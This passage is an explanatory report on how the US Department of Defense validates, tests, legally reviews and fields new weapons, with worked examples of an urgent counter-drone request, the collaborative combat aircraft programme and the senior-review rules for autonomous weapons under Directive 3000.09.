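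The memorandum comes closest to the subject in requiring that experiments take account of *command and control*, the means by which commanders direct their forces and learn what those forces are doing. An experiment with the drone would have to consider how its crew received orders and sent back what the drone saw, but it could do so thoroughly without establishing whether the crew or the software chose the boat.

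Another instruction, which told the services to review their own requirements processes, could weaken human control indirectly. One aim was to give acquisition officials more freedom to accept lower performance in exchange for speed or lower cost. That is sensible when a drone that flies for 22 hours is available now and one that flies for 24 would take three more years. But officials could also use this freedom to weaken or drop an operator's ability to abort an attack, if the Navy had written that ability into the requirement as one measure of performance among many. Doing so would be tempting because a reliable radio link is expensive and an enemy can jam it. Under JCIDS, it was harder for a service to drop a parameter that the council had validated.

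Joint reviewers might still notice that a changed requirement would allow the drone to attack boats that nobody had selected, and the council could withhold its endorsement from that part. But the council would only be advising on a requirement that the Navy had already approved. Ranking problems can't reveal such a change, because a well-written problem doesn't specify what kind of weapon will solve it, or therefore how autonomous the weapon will be.

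The move to the new process also canceled a 2005 memorandum on weapon safety. Like the old safety endorsement, the memorandum was mostly about the safety of the forces that handle munitions, so its cancellation has little bearing on who or what selects a target.

### Software that reads requirements

Staff also use generative AI, software that writes and summarises text, to search and analyse requirements. This is a reasonable use because the joint review boards have been thinly staffed. Software that could read every approved requirement overnight might find that two services were describing the same drone in different words, which a few busy officers could easily miss.

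The tools depend on the Joint Staff's records, which have been unreliable, and they can't find a document that nobody filed. Officers may also read the summary instead of the requirement. If the sentence that lets a drone choose its own targets is on page 40, a summary may leave it out, and reviewers may never know to question it. A tool that finds likely duplicates for an officer to check seems safer than one that interprets documents for the officer.

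### Is the new process working?

As of early December 2026, the Joint Force Requirements Process is less than eleven months old, too new to judge by the weapons it has produced. The memorandum called for the reserve to begin with the budget for fiscal 2027, which started only on 1 October 2026. That first cycle was probably hurried, because the council had until mid-December 2025 to reorganise itself around the ranking and the President normally sends the budget to Congress in February. That left little time to rank problems and run experiments before the Department had to settle its figures.

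In principle, the design addresses much of the criticism of JCIDS. The new office is supposed to run the funded experiments that Patt and Greenwalt wanted, and the council's main product is now the ranking that GAO found missing.

JCIDS also began as a reform, and the new changes may not work as intended. Hegseth and Feinberg promised no new review layers that might slow fielding, but the same memorandum created a board, an office and a reserve with its own rules. If each of these acquires a staff and a schedule of preparatory meetings, the Department may end up with new delays in place of the old ones.

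The other worry is interoperability, because a service may now approve a radio, a data link or a drone before any joint body has reviewed it. The new office may then have to connect systems that were designed separately. Engineers can often do that, but agreeing on a standard beforehand is cheaper. A service that approves its own requirements has less reason to anticipate problems like those the Army and the Marines had at Fallujah.

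The resourcing board's decisions should eventually be better evidence than either set of arguments. If the board ends even two or three programmes that a service wanted to keep, and moves the money to a problem near the top of the list, the new process will have produced choices that GAO could not find in the old one.

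## When can the council itself order that a need be met?

The council can order that a need be met when a combatant commander has an urgent need that a service can start to meet within a year. Once the council approves the request, it becomes a *joint immediate requirement* (JICR), and a service must supply a solution by a deadline. This is the only case in which the council's approval leads directly to fielding. A service can proceed with its own requirement even if the council disagrees, but it must act on a commander's approved request. Most commanders need this process because they cannot buy weapons themselves and the services may give their problems low priority.

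The council approves only the need. Other officials choose the weapon, secure the funding and decide whether it is fit to field. The council's approval does not exempt them from legal review or from the rules on autonomous weapons.

### Two older procedures

The Joint Staff revised the January manual on 5 August 2026 and merged two older procedures into the joint immediate requirement. One procedure covered *joint urgent operational needs*, which arose in operations already under way, and the other covered *joint emergent operational needs*, which arose from operations that a commander expected. The Joint Staff validated both kinds of need under JCIDS, and the services validated urgent needs that concerned only their own forces.

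The Department of the Air Force's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2025) sets out the purchasing rules for these requests. It reprints a Pentagon-wide instruction and adds the Air Force's own guidance. The instruction still uses the older names, but it probably applies to the new requests until it is rewritten. It covers purchases that the services can field in less than two years. Its cost limits match the thresholds above which the council used to review a programme itself, so an urgent purchase can cost billions of dollars.

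When technology could not yet meet a need, a directive from the Department of Defense (2021) barred officials from holding back an interim solution, even a partial one, while engineers worked on something better. If no technology could substantially ease the problem within two years of validation, the requirement was supposed to go into the normal budget process.

Under the new, shorter deadlines, the service must field a first capability within one year of the council's approval and the full capability within two, with one possible extension of up to a year. This favours existing equipment, perhaps with a new sensor or new software. A commander who wants a weapon that nobody has yet designed will have to persuade a service to develop it in the ordinary way.

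### From the request to the first delivery

Suppose explosive drones start attacking an American base beside the strait, thirty at a time, and the defenders are using up missiles that cost far more than the drones. The commander asks for a small interceptor drone. An operator would switch the system on when an attack began, and its software would pick out incoming drones and send interceptors to ram them. That would make the interceptor an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

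The commander submits the request on Monday 1 March 2027. Staff officers have 5 business days for *triage*, to decide whether the request belongs on this route. Reviewers then have 30 business days to assess it and send the council a recommendation. If the council takes another two weeks to decide, the dates are as follows.

| Date | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Urgent request submitted | The combatant commander |
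| By 8 March 2027 | Triage finished | Staff officers |
| By 19 April 2027 | Assessment finished and recommendation sent | Reviewers |
| 3 May 2027 | Need approved | The council |
| By 3 May 2028 | First interceptors fielded | The assigned service and its acquisition official |
| By 3 November 2028 | Written assessment of the fielded interceptors | The service, with testers or users |
| By 3 May 2029 | Full capability fielded | The assigned service |

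The council would decide nine weeks after the request, whereas validation took about 300 days under JCIDS. The new time limits are only targets, and no joint immediate requirement can reach the one-year deadline before August 2027, so it is too early to say whether the services will meet it.

After the approval, one service has to take on the job. Under the older procedures, the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, an office that answered to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, chose the service. The service then appointed a programme manager and a *milestone decision authority*, the official who decides whether a programme may move to its next stage. If the interceptor goes to the Army, the manager has to compare possible solutions, including foreign equipment and changes that need no equipment. The comparison covers the risks of each weapon and the risk to the commander if nothing effective arrives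 on time.

The decision authority then checks whether the chosen solution can be fielded within two years, needs little development, uses proven technology and can be bought at a fixed price. The authority can allow exceptions to all four conditions. If the solution would take too long, the authority may order a partial one or move the programme to another purchasing route. So even if the council orders that the base be protected from drones, the Army can still conclude that the interceptor the commander asked for won't be ready in time.

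The Department also has to find the money, usually by taking it from other programmes during the budget year. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary can speed this up with *rapid acquisition authority*, which lets the Department spend on certain high-priority needs without the usual transfer of funds. Within limits, it also allows waivers of laws and regulations that would slow delivery. The council's approval doesn't imply a waiver, which a named official decides on separately.

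### Legal and policy checks before delivery

Policy and legal questions can come up while reviewers are still assessing the request, such as whether the country that hosts the base would allow armed drones to fly over a nearby town. Lawyers can't review the interceptor itself until someone has chosen one, so that review has to come after the council's approval and before the first delivery, when they can see how the interceptor finds a target and what happens when it misses.

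They may not have long, because Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of September 2026 called for legal reviews of such weapons within about 10 days of the lawyers receiving the information they need. According to a Department press release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the requester must notify the Secretary's office if an approval authority does not act within 30 days. The services also may not repeat a weapons safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. For the interceptor, much would depend on whether officials counted an update to its target-recognition software as a material change.

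Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the memorandum in November. Officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Department's defences against drones. Completed legal reviews go to the Department's General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The correction also removed a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel, and the Pentagon did not immediately explain why.

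Recording refusals in this way puts pressure on reviewers. A lawyer who doubts that the interceptor can tell an attacking drone from a small civilian aircraft may be right to ask for another month, but the records will list that month as a risk the lawyer created. The lawyer can still refuse. According to the release, the memorandum does not authorise breaking the law or compromising the safety of the public or service members.

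The council's approval doesn't satisfy Directive 3000.09 either. If the interceptor is a type that needs senior review, top officials must approve it separately, although the Deputy Secretary can waive that review in cases of "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

### Fielding first, full assessment later

According to the manual, this route bypasses traditional deliberate testing, the long sequence of trials that ordinary programmes go through. The interceptor would still get some testing. Under the older instruction, a short plan replaces the usual master plan, and testers look at performance, safety and lethality, among other things, before the weapon is fielded. The director of operational testing monitors all urgent programmes and oversees some more closely. For those, the director approves the test plans and must agree that the weapon has been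 adequately reviewed and is ready to field. However, the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)* explains that the Secretary of Defense can let certain programmes postpone some tests until after fielding.

A failed test may not stop the weapon. The programme need not fix every deficiency before production or fielding, even those that affect safety. The decision authority consults the users and the body that validated the requirement, then decides which faults the programme must fix and which risks it can accept. The users are expected to work around the rest. For instance, if the interceptor sometimes chased large birds, the Army might field it anyway and tell crews not to switch it on at dawn, when flocks cross the strait.

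There is a good argument for this. The base is under attack while testing goes on, and an interceptor that stops two drones in three may save lives that would be lost waiting for a better one. The commander who asked for it is also well placed to weigh the danger of a faulty weapon against that of having none. But people outside the base, such as the crews of passing civilian aircraft, also bear some of the risk, and nobody consults them about which deficiencies to accept.

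The manual requires a written assessment within six months of first fielding. In the example, the assessment could arrive on 3 November 2028, 18 months after the council approved the need. By then, crews might have been using the interceptors against real attacks for six months. The assessment could still affect the last six months of deliveries, since the full capability isn't due until May 2029. An extension that delayed the first delivery would also delay the assessment.

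How much the Army learns will depend on who does the assessment. Under the older instruction, a test organisation does it in the field if that is practical, and otherwise the programme manager may rely on feedback from users. Crews can report how many attacking drones they destroyed and how often a launcher jammed, but they are less likely to discover a rare error in how the software chooses targets. Suppose the interceptor would mistake the Navy's patrol drone for an attacker whenever the patrol drone and an attacker approached from the same direction. Users would not discover the error if this never happened in the first six months, but a tester could set up the situation in an afternoon.

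The older instruction also requires a decision about the weapon's long-term future. Within a year of operations starting, the service must appoint an official to study whether to dispose of the weapon, keep it for the current operation or turn it into a regular programme with its own budget. The head of the service or agency concerned then has four months to decide on the official's recommendation. If the service keeps the weapon only for the operation, it must repeat that decision at least every two years. These decisions help prevent a temporary purchase from becoming permanent unnoticed, though by the time they are made, the crews will have got used to the interceptor and the service will have spent most of the money.

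### An urgent request for anti-drone missiles

Even an urgent purchase can move slowly. In August 2024, for example, US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, requested a cheaper way to shoot down drone swarms from the air. Iran had attacked Israel with large numbers of drones that April. An official document published in February 2026 described the threat as mass attacks by drones "potentially numbering in the hundreds", according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force awards $145 million sole-source contract to BAE Systems*.

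The Air Force asked companies for ideas in March 2025, seven months after the request, and 43 replied. It chose BAE Systems, which proposed to improve a small laser-guided rocket that US forces had already used against drones. With the existing rocket, the aircrew must keep a laser pointed at the target. The new version adds an infrared seeker that takes over partway, so the crew can turn to the next drone sooner. The crew still picks out each target with the laser, which seems to make the rocket semi-autonomous.

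The Air Force announced the contract, worth up to $145 million over five years, on 12 February 2026, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to upgrade APKWS air-to-air rockets to take-on swarms of enemy* reported. This was 18 months after the request. A first capability was originally required within 24 months of the request, or by August 2026, though Naval News' *U.S. Navy MH-60s, Air Force F-16s Will Soon Fly* also gave the fall of 2026 as the deadline. Between the request and the announcement, over two weeks in June 2025, US forces engaged about 1,200 attack drones, and their fighters fired hundreds of air-to-air missiles.

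The seeker's unfinished technology was one reason to expect delay. The contract included work to bring the seeker to "Technology Readiness Level 7", according to Defense Daily's *BAE Systems To Develop 300 Prototypes For AGR-20F Upgrades Against Drone Swarms*. At that level, a prototype has been shown to work in realistic conditions. The seeker had not reached it when the Air Force signed the contract, although urgent purchases are normally supposed to use proven technology. BAE was to supply parts for 300 prototypes, 100 of them for integration and testing. The other 200 were to stay with forces in the Middle East for further evaluation and for use if fighting broke out, so crews could have fired some in combat before the evaluation ended.

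If the new one-year deadline had applied from the date of the request, the first missiles would have been due six months before the Air Force signed the contract. Even the longest extension would have moved the due date only to August 2026. Faster approval by the council would have helped little, because most of the delay came after approval, while the Air Force was finding a supplier and preparing the contract.

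Equipment that already exists can move much faster. The United States sent more than 20 Merops systems, which launch small drones to intercept other drones, to the Middle East during the 2026 conflict with Iran. They were working there within two weeks of Iran's first counter-strikes, according to a defence official cited in Rozouvan's *US deployed more than 20 Merops C-UASs in CENTCOM for Iran operations*. The interceptors had been flying in Poland the previous November, so nobody had to wait for them to be developed or for the first one to be built. It isn't clear that a joint urgent request played any part in the deployment.

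## Who authorises a new weapon to be fielded?

A new American weapon needs the agreement of acquisition officials, lawyers and the service that will own it, so no single official authorises it from beginning to end. On the faster routes the Department now prefers, however, one person may make several of these decisions at once.

The full sequence is easiest to follow using an ordinary weapon as an example. Suppose the Army wants a new shoulder-fired missile that a soldier aims at one vehicle. The Army's chief of staff has approved the requirement, and Congress has provided initial funding. The missile will cost enough to count as a *major defence acquisition programme*, the legal category for the Department's most expensive purchases.

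### Approval to develop and to build

A programme manager, often a colonel, runs the work, but only the milestone decision authority can approve its progress. At Milestone A this official decides whether companies may start maturing the technology, at Milestone B whether full development may begin, and at Milestone C whether a factory may start making missiles in small batches. Another decision, on full-rate production, comes after soldiers have tested missiles from those batches.

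A refusal is rarely final. The authority can tell the manager to fix the missile's seeker, ask for a cheaper design or approve the next stage with conditions. The Secretary of Defense, or Congress through the budget, usually makes the decision to cancel a large programme.

For most major programmes, the decision authority is the *service acquisition executive*, the civilian who heads a service's purchasing. In the Army, this is an assistant secretary. The Secretary of Defense can assign a programme to someone else, such as the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who is also the Department's defence acquisition executive.

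### Portfolio acquisition executives

A programme executive officer, who supervised a group of related programmes, used to rank between the programme manager and the service acquisition executive. On 7 November 2025 Hegseth announced that *portfolio acquisition executives* would take over this role, with wider powers. Programme managers would report directly to the new executive, whom Hegseth called "the single accountable official" (quoted in Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*).

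These executives still report through the service acquisition executive to the defence acquisition executive, according to *From DAS to WAS* (2025), an analysis of the memorandum by the law firm Covington. But they can trade performance against cost and schedule, with speed as the priority, and their new "capability trade councils" can waive technical standards that no statute requires. For example, the missile's executive might accept a range of 3 kilometres instead of 4 if that brought delivery forward by two years.

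Congress has also written the post of portfolio acquisition executive into law. The statute, which Congress.wiki reproduces, lets the executive change or end the development of a weapon that has run into serious cost growth, technical faults or delays, or that no longer fits a joint capability requirement. This gives the council some indirect influence, because a change it recommended to a joint requirement could provide grounds for stopping a programme, though the executive would still have to decide to stop it.

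The Air Force has gone further by delegating milestone decision authority for most programmes to these executives from 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). The exceptions include programmes in which the service acquisition executive has a special interest, those that the defence acquisition executive decides, and those under Dale White, the manager for critical major weapon systems. White reports directly to the Deputy Secretary.

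The official who decides whether an Air Force weapon is ready for production may now be the one whom Hegseth holds accountable for delivering it quickly. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published with the November memoranda, also aligns the engineers who certify weapons with these officials, the portfolio executives. The Department expects the engineers to help reduce the amount of testing, and it proposes cash awards for programme managers who take risks that succeed. It complained that too many certifying engineers, some without enough expertise, had caused delays and cost overruns. That may well be true, but an engineer who doubts a missile's rocket motor will now have to raise the doubt with someone whose success depends on the delivery date.

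### Routes with fewer decisions

The Department of Defense instruction *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020) sets out several routes for acquiring weapons, including the sequence from Milestone A to full-rate production. The other routes get weapons to units sooner, partly by omitting points at which someone could refuse approval. The Department last amended the instruction on 8 April 2026, according to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

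| Route | Main decisions that remain | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full route | Mature the technology, develop, produce in small batches, produce at full rate | None in general |
| Rapid prototyping | Start the project; decide at the end whether to keep, buy or drop the prototype | Working prototype within five years |
| Rapid fielding | Start the project, which covers both production and delivery | Production begins within six months; fielding ends within five years |
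| Software | Start the project; then release each version | First usable version within about a year, then updates at least yearly |
| Urgent capability | Start development; then produce and field, often as one decision | Under two years |

Rapid prototyping and rapid fielding make up the *middle tier* of acquisition, which Congress created in the defence act for fiscal 2016. A middle-tier programme has no Milestone B or C. If the Army bought its missile by rapid fielding because a company already had a proven design, one approval at the start could be enough to field it to units.

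The Department's strategy also called for delegating middle-tier decisions to the lowest permissible level and replacing the advisory boards that reviewed the programmes with a shared database. Officials would hold a board meeting only when the data showed a problem. This should save time on sound programmes, but it depends on programme offices promptly recording problems in their own work.

Hegseth had already made the software route the preferred one for weapons code in March 2025. A missile's motor and warhead might therefore go through the full sequence while its guidance code goes through the software route, where a much more junior official approves a new version every few months.

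An immature seeker stays immature even if the programme skips a decision. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Department had increased its use of the middle tier but still struggled to deliver quickly and within budget. GAO proposed requiring mature technologies, so someone has to check that they are mature before the work begins.

### Operational testing

Engineers test the missile throughout development to see whether it meets its specification. In *operational testing*, ordinary soldiers fire it in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange, at night and in the rain, against crews who try to evade it. Each service has its own organisation for this; the Army's is the Army Test and Evaluation Command.

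By law, a major programme may not go beyond low-rate production until its initial operational testing is complete and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has reported on it. The Director is a civilian whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. The report goes to the Secretary of Defense and the defence committees of Congress, and must state whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Suitability includes how often the weapon breaks and how long repairs take. A companion law requires realistic tests of a munition's lethality, or of how well a vehicle or aircraft survives being hit.

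The law does not require the report to be favourable, so the decision authority could order full-rate production even after reading that the missile misses half its targets in rain. A bad report does give the Secretary and Congress a reason to act, and sometimes they do. In 1985 Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun, after it did badly in tests. The programme had by then cost about $1.8 billion.

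The Director has more power earlier in the process, because operational testing of a major programme cannot begin until the Director approves the test plan in writing. If the Army proposed to fire every missile in daylight at parked vehicles, the Director could reject the plan, and the programme could not enter full-rate production without the test.

Even that does not prevent fielding, because units can receive weapons from the early batches. In the extreme case, the F-35 fighter, the Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in July 2015, but the Department did not approve full-rate production until March 2024, after the manufacturer had delivered nearly a thousand aircraft. If the Department puts a weapon into operational use before the full-rate decision, the Director must report the test results so far but cannot block its use.

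The statutory bar also applies only to major programmes, which by law exclude middle-tier programmes, whatever their cost. The Director can still oversee a middle-tier programme if enough staff are available.

### The cuts to the test office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Director's office to reduce its staff and eliminate work that was redundant or not required by statute. The order cut the office's civilian jobs from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026). The office's legal duties stayed the same, so about a quarter as many civilians now have to produce the reports that Congress requires.

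*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives Hegseth's reasons for the cut. An internal review had concluded that the office slowed the deployment of the best systems and that some of its functions did not support "agility or resource efficiency". The acquisition strategy later added that the cut returned oversight of most programmes to the services, and that the Department wanted fewer test managers and more testers. This argument has some merit, because the services' own organisations carry out the tests while the Director's staff mainly examine plans and results, so dismissing those staff does not by itself cancel any tests.

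Former senior defence officials told the magazine that the cut might speed up fielding but could remove a critical independent check. The people who run a service's tests belong to the service that wants the weapon. They may be honest about a weapon's failures, but unlike the Director, they do not send their own report to Congress.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) found that the reductions limited the depth and breadth of the office's oversight, including of major programmes. In fiscal 2024 the office had received $10.6 million specifically to expand its oversight of the middle tier, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active middle-tier programmes. Some of the office's staff told GAO that the services might use the middle tier to avoid certain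 operational and live-fire tests.

The figure of 15 reflects more than the cuts, because the office had only recently begun to expand in this area. These findings also don't identify a weapon that reached troops with a dangerous fault because of the cuts. Such a case would be hard to find, because auditors can't count faults that nobody recorded. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) describes the danger as troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

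In June 2026 the office was analysing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress. Senator Warren's office (2026) discussed GAO's review in a letter that August.

### The legal review of weapons

Lawyers have a stronger veto than testers, at least in principle, because nobody in the Department may field an unlawful weapon. Department policy requires a legal review of every weapon the forces intend to acquire. The United States has never joined the 1977 treaty that obliges its members to conduct such reviews, but it has carried them out since the 1970s. A future Secretary could change the review procedure without asking Congress, but could not change the law of war.

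Each service's reviewers are military or civilian lawyers, usually under its judge advocate general, the service's senior uniformed lawyer. They consider whether the weapon would cause needless suffering, whether troops can aim it at a military target, and whether a treaty or other rule of international law bans that kind of weapon. An anti-tank missile should pass easily. It would fail if its warhead were built to wound people with plastic fragments that X-rays cannot detect, because a treaty the United States has joined bans such weapons.

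The legal review is most useful before full development starts, when engineers can still change the design cheaply. Lawyers may need to review the weapon again before production, since the final design can differ from the one proposed. They may also approve a weapon only for certain uses.

Lawyers rely on engineers and testers to find out how often a seeker misidentifies a bus as a tank, so a weak test programme also weakens the legal review.

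A change to the weapon needs a new review if it alters the weapon's effects or how troops will use it, so a new warhead would need one but a longer-lasting battery would not. A software update that let the missile choose among several vehicles after launch would clearly need review, and perhaps the extra approval that some autonomous weapons require. The need is much less clear for an update that retrains the seeker on new pictures of the same tanks, which could improve its aim in the desert but worsen it in snow. The services rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders can't tell which changes the lawyers think need review or how often they refuse approval.

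### The Army's release of equipment to units

Once the Army has a lawful missile in production, it needs a *materiel release* before it can issue the missile to ordinary units. This is a formal finding that the equipment is safe for soldiers to use, performs as it should and has the spare parts, manuals and repair services it needs. Safety specialists, testers and supply officials provide the evidence, and a designated senior official signs the release. This official comes closest to authorising fielding in the everyday sense.

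The Army can grant a conditional release when something is still missing, such as approval to carry the missile in a particular helicopter. The programme office must then explain how and when it will fix this, and units receive the missile with restrictions in the meantime. For an urgent need, the Army can release equipment with less evidence if the receiving command accepts the known risks.

A materiel release mostly protects the people who will handle the missile. Before signing it, the official considers questions such as whether the launcher burns the soldier's shoulder and whether the missile works after a week in a hot truck. The other services have their own procedures. In the Air Force, engineers certify that an aircraft is airworthy, and the command that will fly it declares initial operating capability once enough aircraft, crews and support are ready for missions.

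### One manager for most unmanned systems

If the Army replaced its missile with a small drone that a soldier launched from a tube, someone outside the Army would make most of these decisions. On 29 June 2026 Hegseth signed the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), which gave one official control of the Department's smaller drones, ground robots, counter-drone systems, autonomy and swarming software, and most of its unmanned boats.

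This manager answers to the Deputy Secretary and is the milestone decision authority for the programmes in the portfolio. The manager also decides when a system is ready for mass production, sets its safety certification standards and oversees its operational testing. Where the law allows, the manager can halt the fielding of any system.

The manager has an unusually clear power to refuse, but also strong reasons not to use it. Hegseth created the post because the United States had been slow to field drones in large numbers, and he told the rest of the Department that speed was "paramount". The manager might stop a drone that kept crashing, since crashes waste money and cause embarrassment. The manager would find it harder to stop a drone that flew well but sometimes picked the wrong target, especially if the manager's own staff had overseen the tests.

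Some checks remain outside the manager's control. The Department's General Counsel must approve the choice of the manager's lawyers and supervises them. The under secretary for policy still leads on policy, though the under secretary and the manager must coordinate any changes to the rules on autonomy. The Vice Chairman, who chairs the council, sits on the manager's executive board and so takes part in fielding decisions, although the council itself does not. The manager has no say over how forces use the drones in operations.

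Existing major programmes are exempt, so the services keep their largest unmanned aircraft. One of these is the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft.

### The Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft

Collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets that fly alongside fighters such as the F-35. The fighter's pilot commands the mission, while the uncrewed jets use their own software to navigate, manoeuvre, combine sensor data and employ weapons, according to Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026). The Air Force plans to assign two to each fighter at first, though tests and simulations suggest that a pilot could manage three to five.

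In April 2024 the Air Force hired General Atomics and Anduril to design and build competing prototypes. The General Atomics aircraft first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's that October. In April 2026 a General Atomics prototype crashed shortly after take-off in California, and the company's test flights stopped for about six weeks until a software fix was ready.

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force announced that both aircraft would go into production, four months ahead of schedule. The contracts, whose value it has not disclosed, cover the first three production lots. The service expects to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, out of an eventual fleet of about 1,000. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the portfolio acquisition executive for fighters and advanced aircraft, told reporters that the service had judged the companies on schedule, cost and performance, and that the crash had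 played no part in the choice of two suppliers ("Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production", Air & Space Forces Magazine).

The public can't easily find out who made the decision, which is odd because the reform was meant to make one person accountable. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* quotes the Secretary of the Air Force and the chief of staff, but names nobody as the decision authority. The service acquisition executive would normally decide for a major programme, and U.S. Space Force's *Acquisition leaders detail Warfighting Acquisition Strategy at AFA Symposium* describes William Bailey as performing the duties of that post. The general delegation to portfolio executives took effect 17 days after the announcement, so Helfrich probably did not decide alone, unless the Air Force had delegated this programme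 earlier.

The contracts covered both production and the last stage of development, which the manager of the Army's missile would have faced as separate steps. The Air Force also committed to the aircraft before choosing the software to fly them. It put six companies in a pool of possible software suppliers and paid three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, to compete for six months. A second round will follow, and the service expects to pick a main supplier by summer 2027, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026).

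The Air Force has good reason to buy the aircraft and its software separately. It owns the standard that connects them, so it can replace poor software without replacing the jet, and it will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives crews what they need. But whoever approved production in June approved only the airframe, because the software that will handle its weapons was still in competition. The service can order licences from any of the six companies over six years. The important decisions about what the aircraft does on its own will therefore come later, with each version of the software, and the Air Force has not said publicly who will approve each version for use in combat.

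Weapons tests also seem to have followed the production decision. Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026) reports that by mid-September Anduril's aircraft had fired an inert missile at a simulated target beyond the line of sight, in the programme's first live-fire test. Stassis (2026) reported on 1 December, in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, that the General Atomics aircraft had fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, from its internal weapons bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert.

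Production was also ahead of government funding. The Air Force asked Congress for $996.5 million to buy the aircraft in fiscal 2027, its first such request. In September, General Atomics was building them at its own expense while the government was still developing its funding plans, according to Stassis (2026), in *General Atomics delivers FQ-42 Vengeance to Nevada air base*. Congress can still refuse or reduce the money, but each aircraft the company finishes makes that more awkward.

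General Atomics delivered one of its aircraft to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada on 18 September for continued testing and evaluation. Airmen had already flown practice sorties there with Anduril's version in July and worked out basic tactics. Military personnel therefore have both aircraft, but the first unit is unlikely to be declared ready for missions before summer 2027, because the competing software has until then to become good enough for an initial operating capability.

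## What further approval does an autonomous weapon need?

An autonomous weapon that searches for targets needs two approvals that an ordinary weapon does not. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before fielding. Directive 3000.09 requires this *senior review* in addition to testing, legal review and the usual acquisition decisions, so a weapon can pass it and still fail one of the others. Many autonomous weapons that only defend ships, bases or vehicles are exempt.

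The Congressional Research Service points out that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. According to Lawfare, even some leaders inside the Department of Defense read the original 2012 directive as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems. The 2023 revision was meant to make the rules clearer, and the Department quoted an official who called it "a clarification, not a major change".

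### Is the 2023 text still in force?

The existing policy appears to be still in force. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a September deadline for updating it, which Hegseth missed. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian account of a Washington Post article. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of the same article, said officials were still working on the revision. No update seems to have come out since. Missing the deadline did not repeal the existing policy, so the services still have to follow it.

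Hegseth can replace the directive without a vote in Congress, but a 2023 law requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The committees might therefore learn of a new version before the public does. The June memorandum also called for a classified annex, so part of the policy on military AI may stay secret.

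The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. That could require much less than a person approving each target. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth in a letter how he would limit the risks if a quick rewrite sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

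The American position at United Nations talks in Geneva gives some reason for the worry. RTVI reported that American and Russian diplomats removed several provisions from a draft text on autonomous weapons at the talks, which ended on 4 September. Under one of those provisions, a person would check targets chosen by AI before a strike. But the removal is weak evidence that the Department plans to loosen its own rules, because the 2023 directive doesn't require that check either.

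Senior review is currently required by a document that the Secretary can rewrite, but Congress may write the requirement into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would do this, and would also require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets. The House bill leaves more to the Department. By mid-November the full Senate had not taken up the committee's bill, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both bills expire if Congress has not enacted a final version by 3 January 2027.

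### What the directive covers

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use, whether or not they are lethal. It does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, mines, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, including laser-guided ones.

The directive doesn't apply to sea mines, even though a mine explodes under whatever ship sets it off, with no operator involved. It also doesn't apply to the laser-guided rocket that the Air Force is improving for use against drones, as long as the aircrew hold the laser on the target throughout the rocket's flight. The new version is covered because an infrared seeker takes over partway through the flight. Software at a headquarters that only recommends targets is probably outside the directive too, unless the Department treats it as part of a weapon system, and CSIS wants to close this gap.

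A weapon can be exempt from senior review and still be covered by the directive. Every weapon the directive covers must allow its users to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive does not define. It must also go through realistic testing. If it cannot finish an attack within the time and area its operators intended, it must break off or ask for further instructions.

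### Which weapons need senior review

The Department of Defense put the test into a flow chart. A weapon avoids senior review if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover it, or will forces use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
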